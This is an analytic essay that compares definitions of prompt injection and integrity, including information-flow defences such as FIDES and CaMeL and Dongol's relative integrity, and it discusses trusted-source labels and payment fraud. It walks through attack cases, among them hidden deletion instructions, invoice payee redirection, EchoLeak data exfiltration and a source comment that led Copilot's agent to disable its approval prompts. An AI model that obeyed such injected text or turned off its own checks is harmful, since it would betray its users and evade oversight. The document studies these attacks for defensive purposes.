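Program suppression and contamination can both miss an error when the specification is constant. Suppose a program should always pay £100 but always pays £900. Program suppression is 0 because the correct amount was never uncertain, and contamination is 0 because no attacker can change the amount. Both scores are perfect although every payment is £800 too much, so someone still has to compare the amount with the specification.

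Chothia, Novakovic and Singh, in *Calculating Quantitative Integrity and Security for Imperative Programs*, show how to calculate contamination and suppression for programs in a small language. They also propose a definition of integrity for specifications that allow random outputs, a case that Clarkson and Schneider had left for future work.

### Is information flow a special case of something wider?

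Sandhu classes Biba's one-way flow as a special case of unauthorised modification, and unauthorised modification as a kind of improper modification. Birgisson and colleagues seem to contradict him. Their generalised invariants include program correctness, yet they hold that these invariants cannot express the requirement that untrusted inputs not influence trusted outputs. If flow is one kind of improper modification, it seems that a sufficiently general test for improper modification should cover it.

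Much of the conflict disappears because Sandhu leaves "improper" undefined and treats its meaning as a policy decision. A company could decide that a payment is improper if it would have been different had a stranger sent a different email. Noninterference then falls within his definition because the company's policy requires it. A generalised invariant still cannot express this rule, because it is checked against one run at a time, and the rule compares the actual run with one that never took place.

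The rest of the difference comes from the word "flow", which Sandhu and Birgisson and colleagues use differently. Sandhu means Biba's rules, which a computer can check at each read and write during one run. Birgisson and colleagues mean noninterference, which compares two runs. The two-line program that copies untrusted data into a trusted variable and then overwrites that variable with 0 breaks Biba's rules but satisfies noninterference.

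An invariant that considers only the start and end of a run would miss the forbidden copy in that program. Birgisson and colleagues expect they could easily extend their invariants to cover the steps in between. The extended invariants could express Biba's rules, but still not noninterference, because noninterference compares two runs and even a complete record of one contains no information about the other.

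Sandhu's nesting therefore works for Biba's rules with the ordinary meaning of "unauthorised", since a computer can refuse each forbidden read or write as it happens. It works for noninterference only if "improper" covers comparisons with runs that did not happen. His definition allows this, but because "improper" can include any policy, it gives little help in choosing what to check.

Noninterference also cannot replace the wider definitions. Birgisson and colleagues consider a rule that forbids a certain person to write to a certain file. Noninterference restricts only flows between different levels, so it would allow that person's program to read the file, double its contents and save the result, as long as everything stayed at the same level. The change would violate an invariant requiring the file to end as it began.

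### What the duality was meant to cover

A defender of the duality can accept all these examples and reply that the duality is a claim only about information flow. Birgisson and colleagues state it for "information-flow integrity" and treat invariants separately. Li and colleagues present the shared formula before arguing that integrity also needs conditions on the data. Clarkson and Schneider call the classical duality incomplete, but they show that it extends from yes-or-no rules to amounts of information, since contamination and leakage have the same formula.

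The reply is right about the formula, but integrity had a broader purpose from the start. According to Clarkson and Schneider, Biba's underlying concern was that systems should perform as their designers intended, and only one of his several policies, strict integrity, is the dual of the Bell–LaPadula rules. Meeting that broader goal requires a specification as well as flow rules. The code that returns fh − fh is consistent with the duality, because no untrusted data flows into the number it returns, but it shows that a number with the right label can still be wrong.

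## Which sense definitions of prompt injection assume

The working description of prompt injection, in which text read as "material" for a task "steers" what the model does, mixes two senses of integrity. Whether text counts as "material" is a question of provenance, because it depends on who supplied the text and through what channel. "Steers" implies that the model would otherwise have acted differently, which is a question of invariance. The description doesn't specify whether the text must contain an instruction, whether its content must be false, or whether anyone must be harmed. Published definitions differ on these points, and therefore on what counts as an attack.

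### From misplaced commands to unintended behaviour

Simon Willison, a software developer, named prompt injection in September 2022 and compared it to SQL injection at the same time (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*). By that analogy, prompt injection happens when a model treats untrusted text as an instruction. This definition mainly concerns provenance, because the fault is that text from the wrong source acts as a command, even if the command is harmless.

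Official definitions emphasise the result instead. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of common software weaknesses, describes prompt injection in its 2025 list for language models as input that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI similarly describes it as changing a system's input so that the system behaves in unintended ways. Altered behaviour is a failure of invariance, but calling it "unintended" also requires a specification to compare it with. It isn't obvious whose intention counts if, for example, the bookkeeper asks the assistant for a payment that its developer never meant it to make.

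Liu, Jia and colleagues define prompt injection by tasks rather than intention in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2024). An application has a target task, consisting of an instruction and data, and the attacker changes the data so that the application carries out an injected task instead. This definition requires invariance of only one output, which task the application performs. Researchers can test this easily because they choose both tasks in advance. But the definition fits poorly when an attack leaves most of the target task intact. For example, if an attack makes an assistant pay the right supplier the wrong amount, the assistant has done its target task badly, but can hardly be said to have done a different one.

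### A rule about what may reach the prompt

*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) defines prompt injection as untrusted input entering a prompt in a way that changes its intended behaviour. In the paper's example, a merchant hides an instruction to delete a database table in the description of a tea. An agent asked to summarise the products reads the description and deletes the table.

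They argue that the underlying problem is one of data flow, and propose the rule that "unsanitized data should not flow into the prompt". Suppose the agent queries a database and the results go into its prompt. The rule then requires that

for every output row o and every stored value v, if v contributes to o, then v is not unsanitised.

To enforce it, the database marks every row as unsanitised when a user or agent writes it. A check, such as a search for forbidden patterns or a review by a person, can change the mark. When the agent runs a query, the database removes any result that depends on an unsanitised row.

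This rule is about provenance, with a form of endorsement added, and it doesn't match the definition before it. The definition depends on whether the text changed the agent's behaviour, whereas the rule depends on how one query result came about. An honest description of the tea that nobody has checked therefore breaks the rule, although it changes nothing the agent does. If a malicious description gets past the pattern search, it satisfies the rule and may still take over the agent. Summers and colleagues call their policy conservative and simple, and note that most agents take many steps and use tools other than a database.

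### Violations of the original task

*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines success for an attack that leaves the answer looking normal. In its example, a user asks for a public workshop announcement based on planning notes. The notes give a 10 a.m. start and include the organiser's phone number, which the user wants left out. An attacker who adds an instruction to the notes could try to make the model abandon the announcement, write an otherwise correct one that says 11 a.m., or write an accurate one that includes the phone number.

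In this definition, the input is a pair (t, u), where t contains the user's request and the system's instructions, and u is the untrusted content. The attacker may add an instruction δ to u but may not change anything else. Each attack is defined by a target outcome and the part of that outcome that violates the original task. δ cannot change what counts as correct. The attack succeeds if the system follows δ and produces the violation, even if the rest of the output differs from the target.

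The definition therefore needs both accuracy and a causal link. The result must be wrong or harmful by the standard of the original task, and it must have come about because the system followed the attacker's instruction. To support the causal link, Gong and colleagues discard violations that also occur in a run without the attack. This is a limited form of the comparison between runs that invariance requires, and a single run without the attack is weak evidence when the model's answers vary randomly.

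Results on their benchmark, NTBench, suggest that an attack's success depends heavily on its target. They tried up to three attacks per sample on seven models. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, attacks with fixed targets succeeded on 3.2% of the language-task samples. The rate was 36.7% when the targets were slightly wrong answers and 18.4% when they were harmful ones. A definition that covered only a switch to an unrelated task would exclude many of these failures.

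### Integrity as conformity to norms

None of the three senses fully covers the meaning of "integrity" in "contextual integrity", a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of its context. For example, a patient's diagnosis may properly go to her doctor but not to her employer.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, extend the theory from sharing information to taking actions, and define prompt injection as a violation of contextual integrity. A norm has five parameters. For the invoice, they are roughly:

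- the **sender**, who originated the request for payment
- the **receiver**, who gets the money
- the **subject**, whose interests are at stake, here the company's
- the **information type**, which in their extension includes the kind of action, here a payment
- the **transmission principle**, the authority for the action, here the bookkeeper's request.

Many attacks supply a false value for one of these parameters that would make the action appropriate if it were true. A forged system message gives a false sender, and a claim that earlier instructions no longer apply gives a false authority. An attack need not contain a suspicious instruction. In one of their examples, an email requests a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. Whether the agent should act depends on whether the approval is real, which separating instructions from data doesn't establish.

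To test this, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian made 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. In one version the clause claimed that the assistant had authority to act, and in the other it was neutral. Two prompt injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then gave the emails to an assistant that could send replies. In some runs the user had authorised it only to read, and in others to reply as well.

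| Model | Reading only, neutral email | Reading only, email claims authority | Replies authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | over 97% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | over 99% |

The percentages show how often the assistant sent a reply. It should never have replied in the first two columns, and it should nearly always have replied in the last. The same reply to the same email can therefore be right or wrong depending on what the user has delegated, which is hard to express as a property of the email.

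The false claims made little difference, though, raising the rate by 4.2 and 3.1 percentage points. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that the models generally fail to respect the limits of what the user has allowed. Measuring how far the emails caused this would also require emails that request no reply. The cause matters less on their account than on one based on invariance, because an action can violate a norm without any attacker causing it. For instance, they found that the models sometimes applied permission for one request to another request in the same message.

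They also argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without blocking some legitimate actions. A policy that ignores claims of approval blocks some actions that really were approved, while one that accepts them allows attacks that falsely claim approval. This holds only if the agent cannot tell true claims from false ones, which it could do by asking the head of department through a channel the attacker doesn't control.

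### What FIDES and CaMeL enforce

Some agent designs rely on labels instead of trying to recognise attacks. Microsoft's FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL both use a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. A planner chooses the tool calls, and a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), this keeps untrusted data from tainting the planner's context.

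*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as a system in which a planner sees only the trusted request and turns it into a short program. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. Suppose the program reads messages from a channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a note. A malicious message cannot add a step, because the program is already written, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and can block the note if the address came from an untrusted source.

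FIDES, the system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), decides which data to hide while the agent runs. It gives every message and tool result an integrity label, which in the simplest version is either trusted or untrusted. If a result would lower the label of the planner's context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents. The basic integrity policy allows a consequential tool call only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. A finer policy could require a trusted recipient for a message but allow untrusted text in its body.

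In the invoice example, FIDES would hide the supplier's email if it were labeled untrusted. The quarantined model could extract the account number and the total, but both would still be untrusted, so the basic policy would block the payment. The company could instead take the account number from its own records and allow only the total to come from the email, an approach similar to delimited endorsement.

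FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to a fixed type of answer. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so a policy may accept it where it would reject free text. The harm one bit can do depends on the question. If the answer decides whether the company pays, an attacker who controls that bit can release the money.

Both designs use provenance labels to approximate invariance for tool calls, but they do not check whether the invoice is correct. On the AgentDojo benchmark, FIDES stopped every attack when suitable policies were on. Some attacks succeeded with the policies off, so hiding data from the planner was not enough. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection of the kinds CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded.

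Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee they prove about secrets covers direct flows of data, but not what an observer might infer from which tools the agent calls. They consider full noninterference too restrictive for an agent. Their model also excludes timing and network packet size, and their example policies treat replies to the user as harmless. They add that a language model can misread a request even when all its data is trusted. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude attacks whose result is only text, such as a misleading summary. CaMeL's designers also demonstrated two ways their system leaks information indirectly.

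### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

FIDES and CaMeL enforce policies that someone has to write. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) looks for a criterion that doesn't need a separate policy for each task. Plain noninterference is too strict for a useful agent, and checking whether the model obeyed an injected instruction doesn't work either. Suppose Alice has told her assistant to send her availability to anyone who requests a meeting. A stranger's email instructs the assistant to send her availability, without requesting a meeting, and the assistant obeys. The stranger has learnt only what he would have learnt by requesting a meeting.

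Dongol solves this by comparing the agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan, which a trusted planner fixes before either reads untrusted text. Both have the same monitor, which allows or refuses each tool call. The difference is that the reference agent reads untrusted text as data but never obeys it. In the meeting example, the reference agent also sends the availability when it receives a genuine request, so the injection discloses nothing new.

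That work deals only with leaks. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, applies the same comparison to actions and calls the result relative integrity. A trusted input is a value the agent reads from a trusted source, such as the user's request. An effect is a tool request the monitor allows, such as a payment or a deletion. For a run r, T(r) is the list of its trusted inputs, and TE(r) is the combined list of its trusted inputs and effects, in the order they occur. Untrusted text appears in neither list.

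An agent has relative integrity if the following holds for any two of its completed runs r₁ and r₂:

if T(r₁) = T(r₂) and TE(r₁) ≠ TE(r₂), then the reference has runs s₁ and s₂ with TE(s₁) = TE(r₁) and TE(s₂) = TE(r₂).

Each reference run must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the run it reproduces, but it may read different untrusted text.

The first half of the condition picks out pairs of runs, which Dongol calls siblings, where something other than the trusted inputs changed what the agent did. The second half tests whether the reference could have done the same things after reading *some* untrusted text. Plain noninterference would reject every pair of siblings, whereas relative integrity rejects only pairs in which at least one run is impossible for the reference, whatever untrusted text it reads.

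The order of events matters too. Suppose the bookkeeper asks for a payment and later cancels it. The assistant does nothing wrong if it pays before the cancellation arrives, but an attacker might delay the payment until afterward. Both runs have the same trusted inputs and effects, but in a different order. Because TE records the order, the definition can classify the delayed payment as an attack, provided the reference respects cancellations.

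### The four invoices

Dongol's main example is almost the same as the bookkeeper's request. A user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The reference makes one payment, to the payee and for the amount on the invoice. The agent receives one of four invoices and does whatever it says:

| Invoice | What the agent does | Could the reference do the same? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
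| Ordinary | pays Bob | yes, with this invoice | accepted |
| Tells the agent to change the payee to Mallory | pays Mallory | yes, with an invoice that names Mallory as the payee | accepted |
| Tells the agent to pay Mallory £1,000 as well | pays Bob and Mallory | no, it pays only once | rejected |
| Tells the agent to delete Bob's email afterwards | pays Bob and deletes the email | no, it never deletes anything for this task | rejected |

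The second verdict is right even though Mallory gets the money. An attacker who can write the invoice could have put Mallory's name in the payee field, and the reference would have paid her without obeying any instruction, so the injection gives the attacker nothing he didn't already have. The fault is in the plan, which pays whoever the invoice names. If the company changes the plan to pay only known suppliers, the reference can no longer pay Mallory, and an agent that still pays her because of an instruction in an email will fail.

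Counting payments proves that the third invoice breaks relative integrity. The plan contains one payment command and never returns to it, so the reference makes at most one payment whatever it reads. The agent makes two payments when it reads the third invoice, but only one in a sibling run where it reads an ordinary invoice. Because that sibling run exists, the reference has to reproduce the run with two payments, which it can't do.

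Suppose an agent always makes the same two payments, to Bob and to Mallory, whatever the invoice says. The reference can't reproduce this either, but the agent still has relative integrity. Its runs with the same trusted inputs all have the same effects, so no run has a sibling and the condition never applies. Dongol calls this a bug and not a vulnerability, because no attacker can change the outcome. A stronger definition, reachable relative integrity, drops the sibling condition, so this agent fails it.

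The distinction between a bug and a vulnerability is less clear than this example suggests. Suppose the agent pays Bob the amount on the invoice and also always pays Mallory £1,000. Two invoices for different amounts now lead to different effects, so the runs are siblings, and the agent fails because the reference pays only once. Yet the extra payment is the same bug as before, and the attacker has no more control over it. The agent fails because the definition depends on whether the effects varied as a whole, not on which of them the attacker changed.

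Random choices cause a similar problem. If a model sometimes makes an extra payment by chance, its runs differ, so it fails the definition even if nobody has attacked it. Dongol describes a variant that holds the model's random choices fixed and compares only runs with different untrusted text.

### Three published attacks

Dongol applies relative integrity to formal models of three published attacks and proves each verdict with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The verdicts apply only to the models, which simplify the real systems.

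AgentDojo banking fails. A user asks the agent to pay a bill that contains an instruction to transfer money to the attacker. The agent makes both payments, like the agent with the third invoice. Withdrawing the payment tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted text would prevent the transfer, but the agent could no longer pay the bill. Allowing payments only to known billers would block the attacker's account, but an injection could still make the agent pay a listed biller twice. The model leaves out the language model itself, the agent's other tools and attacks that use several smaller transfers.

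EchoLeak passes, although it leaks data. An email made Microsoft 365 Copilot put the user's private data in the web address of an image in its answer. When the user's software fetched the image, the attacker received the data. In the model, the reference would make the same request if an email already contained an image address with that data in it, so the agent has no effect that the reference lacks. But EchoLeak fails the companion test for leaks, because the attacker learns something the reference would not have revealed. The model omits the detector and link filter that the real attack bypassed.

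CVE-2025-53773 fails. A comment in a source file contained instructions for GitHub Copilot's agent to turn off its own approval prompts and then run a command. The agent could edit the settings file without approval, and that edit removed the protection against the command. The reference never runs the command, because the model treats every command that needs approval as refused. The model therefore doesn't represent a user who clicks "approve".

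EchoLeak passes because the reference may read text that the attacker could not have written. To reproduce the request, an email has to contain the user's data, which the attacker didn't yet know. In another of Dongol's models, a support desk sends order details to customers whose email contains the right credential, but an injection makes the language model accept an email without one. Relative integrity holds, because an honest customer with the credential would get the same reply. This time the system also passes the test for leaks, because the reference already reveals whether a guessed credential is right. Dongol therefore adds relative robustness, a stricter property that the support desk fails. It requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the effects.

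### Four test texts

Four cases show where the definitions differ. In each, the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice, and the company owes £100. In the first three, an attacker has taken over the supplier's mailbox.

1. **Harmful instruction.** The email tells the assistant to delete the company's customer records instead of paying, and it does.
2. **False fact.** The invoice states a total of £900 and contains no instruction. The assistant pays £900.
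3. **Redundant instruction.** The invoice is correct, and the email also tells the assistant to pay it. The assistant does so, exactly as it would have done anyway.
4. **Trusted source.** The email is harmless, but the company's own supplier file, which only staff can edit, contains the instruction to delete the records. An employee left it there by mistake, and the assistant obeys it instead of paying.

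The table shows whether each case counts as an injection or, for the two rules about data, whether it breaks the rule. The FIDES row assumes the basic policy, with every argument trusted.

| Definition or rule | Harmful instruction | False fact | Redundant instruction | Trusted source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text acts as a command (Willison's parallel) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Input causes unintended behaviour (OWASP, NIST) | yes | unclear | no | yes |
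| Injected task replaces target task (Liu) | yes | no | no | no |
| No unsanitised data in the prompt (Summers and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | only if unsanitised |
| Consequential calls need trusted data (Costa and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Instruction causes a violation of the task (Gong and colleagues) | yes | no | no | no |
| Action violates the norms of its context (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian) | yes | yes | no | yes |
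| Effects go beyond the reference's (Dongol) | yes | no | no | no |

Everyone counts a harmful instruction in an email as prompt injection. It violates integrity in all three senses because the text comes from an untrusted source, the result is wrong, and a different email would have led to a different result.

Whether the false fact counts as prompt injection depends on whether the account requires an instruction. Willison's parallel, Liu's definition and NTBench exclude it because the assistant is still doing its own task with the data it received. It does not violate relative integrity because the reference would also pay the £900 on the invoice. It counts under the contextual account because the false total makes an inappropriate payment look appropriate. It also violates the two data rules, but a correct invoice from the same mailbox would violate them too. The OWASP and NIST definitions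 don't settle the case, because the bookkeeper intended the assistant to pay the invoice but not to pay £800 too much.

Definitions differ on whether obeying the redundant instruction is itself a fault. By analogy with SQL injection it is, because untrusted text has acted as a command. Under the definitions based on results, nothing has gone wrong, because the assistant makes the payment that the bookkeeper asked for. Under the data rules, the case is again the same as an ordinary invoice, because those rules don't depend on what the email says.

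The instruction in the supplier file has the same wording and result as in the first case, but a different origin. Provenance therefore decides the verdict under Willison's parallel and the FIDES policy. A trusted file may enter the FIDES planner's context, and the deletion then counts as a trusted call. CaMeL would probably avoid the deletion whatever the file's origin, because its planner writes the program before reading the file. Liu's definition and NTBench require an attacker to have changed the data, and nobody has. The deletion satisfies relative integrity because it happens whatever the attacker's email contains, so it is the same kind of bug as the two fixed payments. It is still a failure under OWASP, NIST and the contextual account, because the bookkeeper asked for a payment and got a deletion.

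Liu, Gong and Dongol classify all four texts the same way, but would differ on Dongol's second invoice, which tells the agent to change the payee. If the correct outcome was to pay Bob, NTBench would count a payment to Mallory as a successful attack, because the agent followed an injected instruction and paid the wrong person. Under Liu's definition, the answer depends on whether paying Mallory is a new task or the original task done badly. Relative integrity allows the payment, because the attacker could have achieved the same result by writing Mallory's name in the payee field.

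## Why a trusted source does not make a text true or safe to act on

FIDES, CaMeL and the database rule of Summers and colleagues all use labels about a text's origin to decide what an agent may do with it. A "trusted" label does not mean that the text is correct or that the agent can safely follow instructions in it.

The argument has three premises:

1. A label records where a text came from and how far the company trusts that origin.
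2. Trusted authors sometimes send false text.
3. Whether an action is safe depends partly on facts unrelated to the text's origin, such as how much money the company has in the bank.

A label showing that a text came from a trusted source does not guarantee that the text is true, because some texts with that label are false. The label does not guarantee that the text is safe to act on either, because yesterday's email keeps its label even if the company's bank balance falls overnight.

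Trusted authors can send false text by mistake, as when Ana, the supplier's clerk, mistypes an amount. They may also lie. *An Overview of Computer Security* gives the example of an accountant who keeps a firm's books and embezzles money by sending it overseas and hiding the transactions. Controls that keep outsiders away from the books don't stop him, because changing the books is his job. Authors also repeat what others tell them. If Ana copies a courier's charge into her invoice without checking it, any error the courier made will appear in an email that really came from her.

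Authors can also lose control of their accounts. If a thief sends an email using Ana's password, the label "written by Ana" is wrong. Software can usually establish only that the email was "sent from Ana's account", and that label can be correct even when every statement in the email is false.

In practice, companies trust a source before they have checked what it sends, so a trusted source can still send false text. If "trusted" meant that a source never sent false text, the label would guarantee truth, but it would save no work, because a company would have to find out whether each new email was true before applying it. *An Overview of Computer Security* notes that integrity is often hard to evaluate because it relies on assumptions about the source.

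### Eight invoices

A text may or may not come from a trusted source, be true, or be safe to act on, in any combination. In the table, an email is trusted if it comes from Ana through an account that only she controls, true if all its statements are correct, and safe to act on if doing what it asks would not harm the company. Each row is a separate case, and the company owes the supplier £100 unless the row gives another figure.

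| Origin | Content | Acting on it | The email |
|---|---|---|---|
| trusted | true | safe | Ana asks for the £100 that the company owes |
| trusted | true | unsafe | Ana correctly asks for £100, but paying today would leave too little for wages |
| trusted | false | safe | Ana gives the wrong delivery date, but the right amount and account |
| trusted | false | unsafe | Ana asks for £100 when the company owes £80 |
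| untrusted | true | safe | An unknown courier forwards Ana's correct, unpaid invoice |
| untrusted | true | unsafe | A stranger correctly says that the company owes £100 and asks for its bank statement |
| untrusted | false | safe | A stranger pretends to be Ana and sends an exact copy of her correct, unpaid invoice |
| untrusted | false | unsafe | A stranger says that the supplier's bank details have changed and gives his own |

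Knowing two of the three properties is not enough to work out the third. A genuine, correct invoice may be unsafe to pay on Thursday but safe to pay on Friday, if wages go out in between. The stranger who pretends to be Ana is lying about who sent the request, but paying it still gets the supplier the money it is owed.

Whether a text is safe depends on what is done with it, so inspecting the text alone cannot settle the question. The forged bank details are dangerous if the assistant uses them to make a payment, but harmless if the bookkeeper has only asked how many emails arrived today. A company that refuses to act on any untrusted email will stop the forgery, but it will also ignore the courier's correct invoice.

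### A good source is still evidence

These eight cases are not equally common. If Ana's last 200 invoices were right, the next one probably is too, and it would be foolish to treat her emails like a stranger's. *An Overview of Computer Security* also says that the source of information may bear on its accuracy. A label can be good evidence without being a guarantee, but how good it is depends on what the sender is asking for.

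Here is an example with assumed figures. On a trusted channel, 1 message in 100 is a forgery. Every forgery asks the company to pay into a new bank account, while only 1 genuine message in 1,000 does. Out of 100,000 messages:

| | Asks for new bank details | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Genuine | 99 | 98,901 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,099 | 98,901 | 100,000 |

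Of the 1,099 messages that ask for new bank details, 1,000 are forgeries, or about 91%. In symbols,

P(forged | request) = (0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91.

If 99% of the messages on a channel are genuine, and every forgery asks for new bank details but only one in a thousand genuine messages does, then a message that asks for new bank details is probably a forgery. Under these assumptions, a message that doesn't ask is certain to be genuine. Both messages carry the same source label, so a company that looks only at the label will trust the request too much and the other messages slightly too little.

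The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If 1 message in 1,000 is a forgery, half of the requests for new bank details are forged. At 1 in 10,000, the share falls to 9%. To reach 1%, the company would need a channel with about one forgery in 99,000 messages. The share also falls to about half if forgeries stay at 1 in 100 but suppliers change banks ten times as often.

The company can get more evidence instead of looking for a nearly perfect channel. Suppose the bookkeeper phones the supplier on a number she already has, the real supplier always confirms a genuine change, and a fraudster fakes the confirmation 1 time in 50. Then 20 forged and 99 genuine requests pass, so the forged share falls from 91% to 17%. If she instead calls the number given in the email, the fraudster can answer every time, and the share stays at 91%.

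A 17% risk may still be too high for a payment. The company would lose £17 on average for every £100 it sent to a new account, so it might want another check before a large transfer.

### Payment fraud

Criminals make this kind of request on a large scale. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes business email compromise as a scam aimed at people who work with suppliers or regularly make wire transfers. Fraudsters take over email accounts, or other channels such as phone numbers and virtual meeting applications, to obtain unauthorised transfers.

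| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Reported losses | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |

The average loss in 2025 was about $123,000 per complaint, and only investment fraud cost victims more in total. These figures cover only reported losses, so the true losses could be higher. They also don't show how often the sender's label was correct, because some fraudsters only imitated a trusted sender. In August 2025, for instance, people buying a home received an email impersonating their attorneys and wired more than $449,000.

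In March 2025, an elderly buyer in Missouri was about to complete a property purchase when they received an email with instructions to wire over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The email appeared to come from the title company, the firm that handles the paperwork and money in the sale. The FBI calls the email compromised, which suggests that someone had taken over a genuine email account. If so, the sender's address and any signature from its domain would have been correct, and only the bank details would have been false.

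Investigators had the receiving account frozen. Its owner was also a victim, led by another scam to expect an overpayment and told to pass $1 million on to an account in Hong Kong.

A month later, a city government in Oregon wired over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the city's bank to confirm the instructions. The instructions were fraudulent, and the city's bank recalled the transfer. A record about the account saved the money, and the fraudsters could not have changed that record by writing a more convincing email.

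### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services have a similar problem with informants. Part of the case for the 2003 invasion of Iraq rested on an informant code-named Curveball, who said he had worked as a chemical engineer in Iraq's biological weapons programme. He had fabricated his claims, so even a perfect record that they came from him would not have made them true.

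One response is to grade a source and its information separately. The Admiralty code, which NATO countries use, gives the source a letter and the information a number:

| Source | | Information | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | completely reliable | 1 | confirmed by other sources |
| B | usually reliable | 2 | probably true |
| C | fairly reliable | 3 | possibly true |
| D | not usually reliable | 4 | doubtful |
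| E | unreliable | 5 | improbable |
| F | reliability cannot be judged | 6 | truth cannot be judged |

A source graded E has proved unworthy of confidence in the past, while a source graded F is new, so F is not a worse grade than E. An analyst can give information a grade of 1 only if it comes from a different source than the information they already have, so two forwarded copies of one invoice do not confirm each other.

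In the company's mailbox, an invoice from a usually reliable supplier might be rated B4 if it charges for ten boxes but the warehouse's receipt shows eight. An invoice from an unknown courier might be rated F1 if its figures match the company's own records. A single label of "trusted" or "untrusted" cannot show that the source and the content were rated differently.

The code tells raters to grade the source (the letter) and the information (the number) independently, but they often don't. They most often choose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, and they tend not to give a low grade to information from a highly reliable source. They may use the source's grade as a guide to the information's grade, but not the other way round. This is not necessarily a mistake, because reliable sources do tend to provide true information, but a number that only repeats the letter adds no information.

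In an early experiment, people received reports that already had one grade for the source and another for the information, and estimated how likely each report was to be true. About a quarter treated the two scales as independent, while most assumed they were closely linked. The information's grade influenced their answers more than the source's grade did. Each person read the grades consistently, but different people attached very different probabilities to the same grade.

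The experimenters suggested a scale with a single figure for the probability that a report is true, based on everything known, including the source's reliability. A company deciding whether to pay an invoice would find such a figure easier to use. But if it later learned that someone had hijacked the supplier's account, it would need to know how much of the figure came from trust in the supplier in order to correct it. Recording the grades separately makes that correction easier.

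### When the trusted source is a collection

Many assistants search a collection of documents, such as a company's internal wiki, and copy the passages that best match a question into the model's prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The company may label the whole collection as trusted because only staff can edit it. But staff make mistakes, leave outdated pages up and save text from outside the company.

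An employee might file an attacker's email about new bank details in the supplier's folder. The next month, the assistant searches that folder for the supplier's account number and finds the attacker's. The attacker never had access to the folder. The employee changed the email's label from untrusted to trusted by moving it there without checking it.

If the folder also contains the real account number, the model has to choose between the two numbers. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download) handle such conflicts. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organisations. The two tables in each pair disagreed on one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and each named an invented source. They then measured how much the source names changed the probability of each answer.

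The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But this preference disappeared when a less trusted source's table appeared more than once. The researchers compared a government agency's table with a conflicting claim from social media in three arrangements:

| How the prompt shows the social media claim | Average shift from the result without it | Source the models favour |
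|---|---|---|
| one table, naming two users | 6 points | government |
| the same user's table, twice | 30 points | social media |
| two identical tables from different users | 34 points | social media |

Two people who agree can be better evidence than one, but a second copy of one person's table adds no evidence. The models tested were influenced mainly by the number of copies. Telling them to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Training one small model further and giving it a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

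This test did not involve an attack, and the models had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step. Newer models may do better. Still, an attacker who gets two copies of a page into a collection creates the same arrangement, and he can type the name of a government agency at the top of each copy. A preference for official sources only helps if the software adds the source's name from its own records and the page's author cannot supply it.

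Models can also give too much weight to signs of expertise. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave estimates of, for example, how many customers a business keeps. One source disagreed with the rest, and the researchers varied how it supported its figure. They scored its influence as

(model's estimate − average of the others) / (dissenter's figure − average of the others),

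so 0 means that the model followed the others and 1 means that it followed the dissenter.

In some versions, the dissenter described a plausible method but gave impossible statistics. In one, the dissenter claimed a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400, when the real margin would be roughly 50 to 60 times larger. Adding impossible statistics to a plausible method increased the dissenter's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones.

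All six models identified the impossible margin in at least 95% of cases when they reviewed the claim about customers on its own. They were much worse at spotting a subtler error in a marketing claim, and they criticised every valid claim. In the conversation, they questioned the statistics far less often. In one example, the others put customer retention at about 82% and the dissenter said 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the dissenter's margin suspicious but then estimated 52% to 55%, which is an influence score of 0.82 to 0.91.

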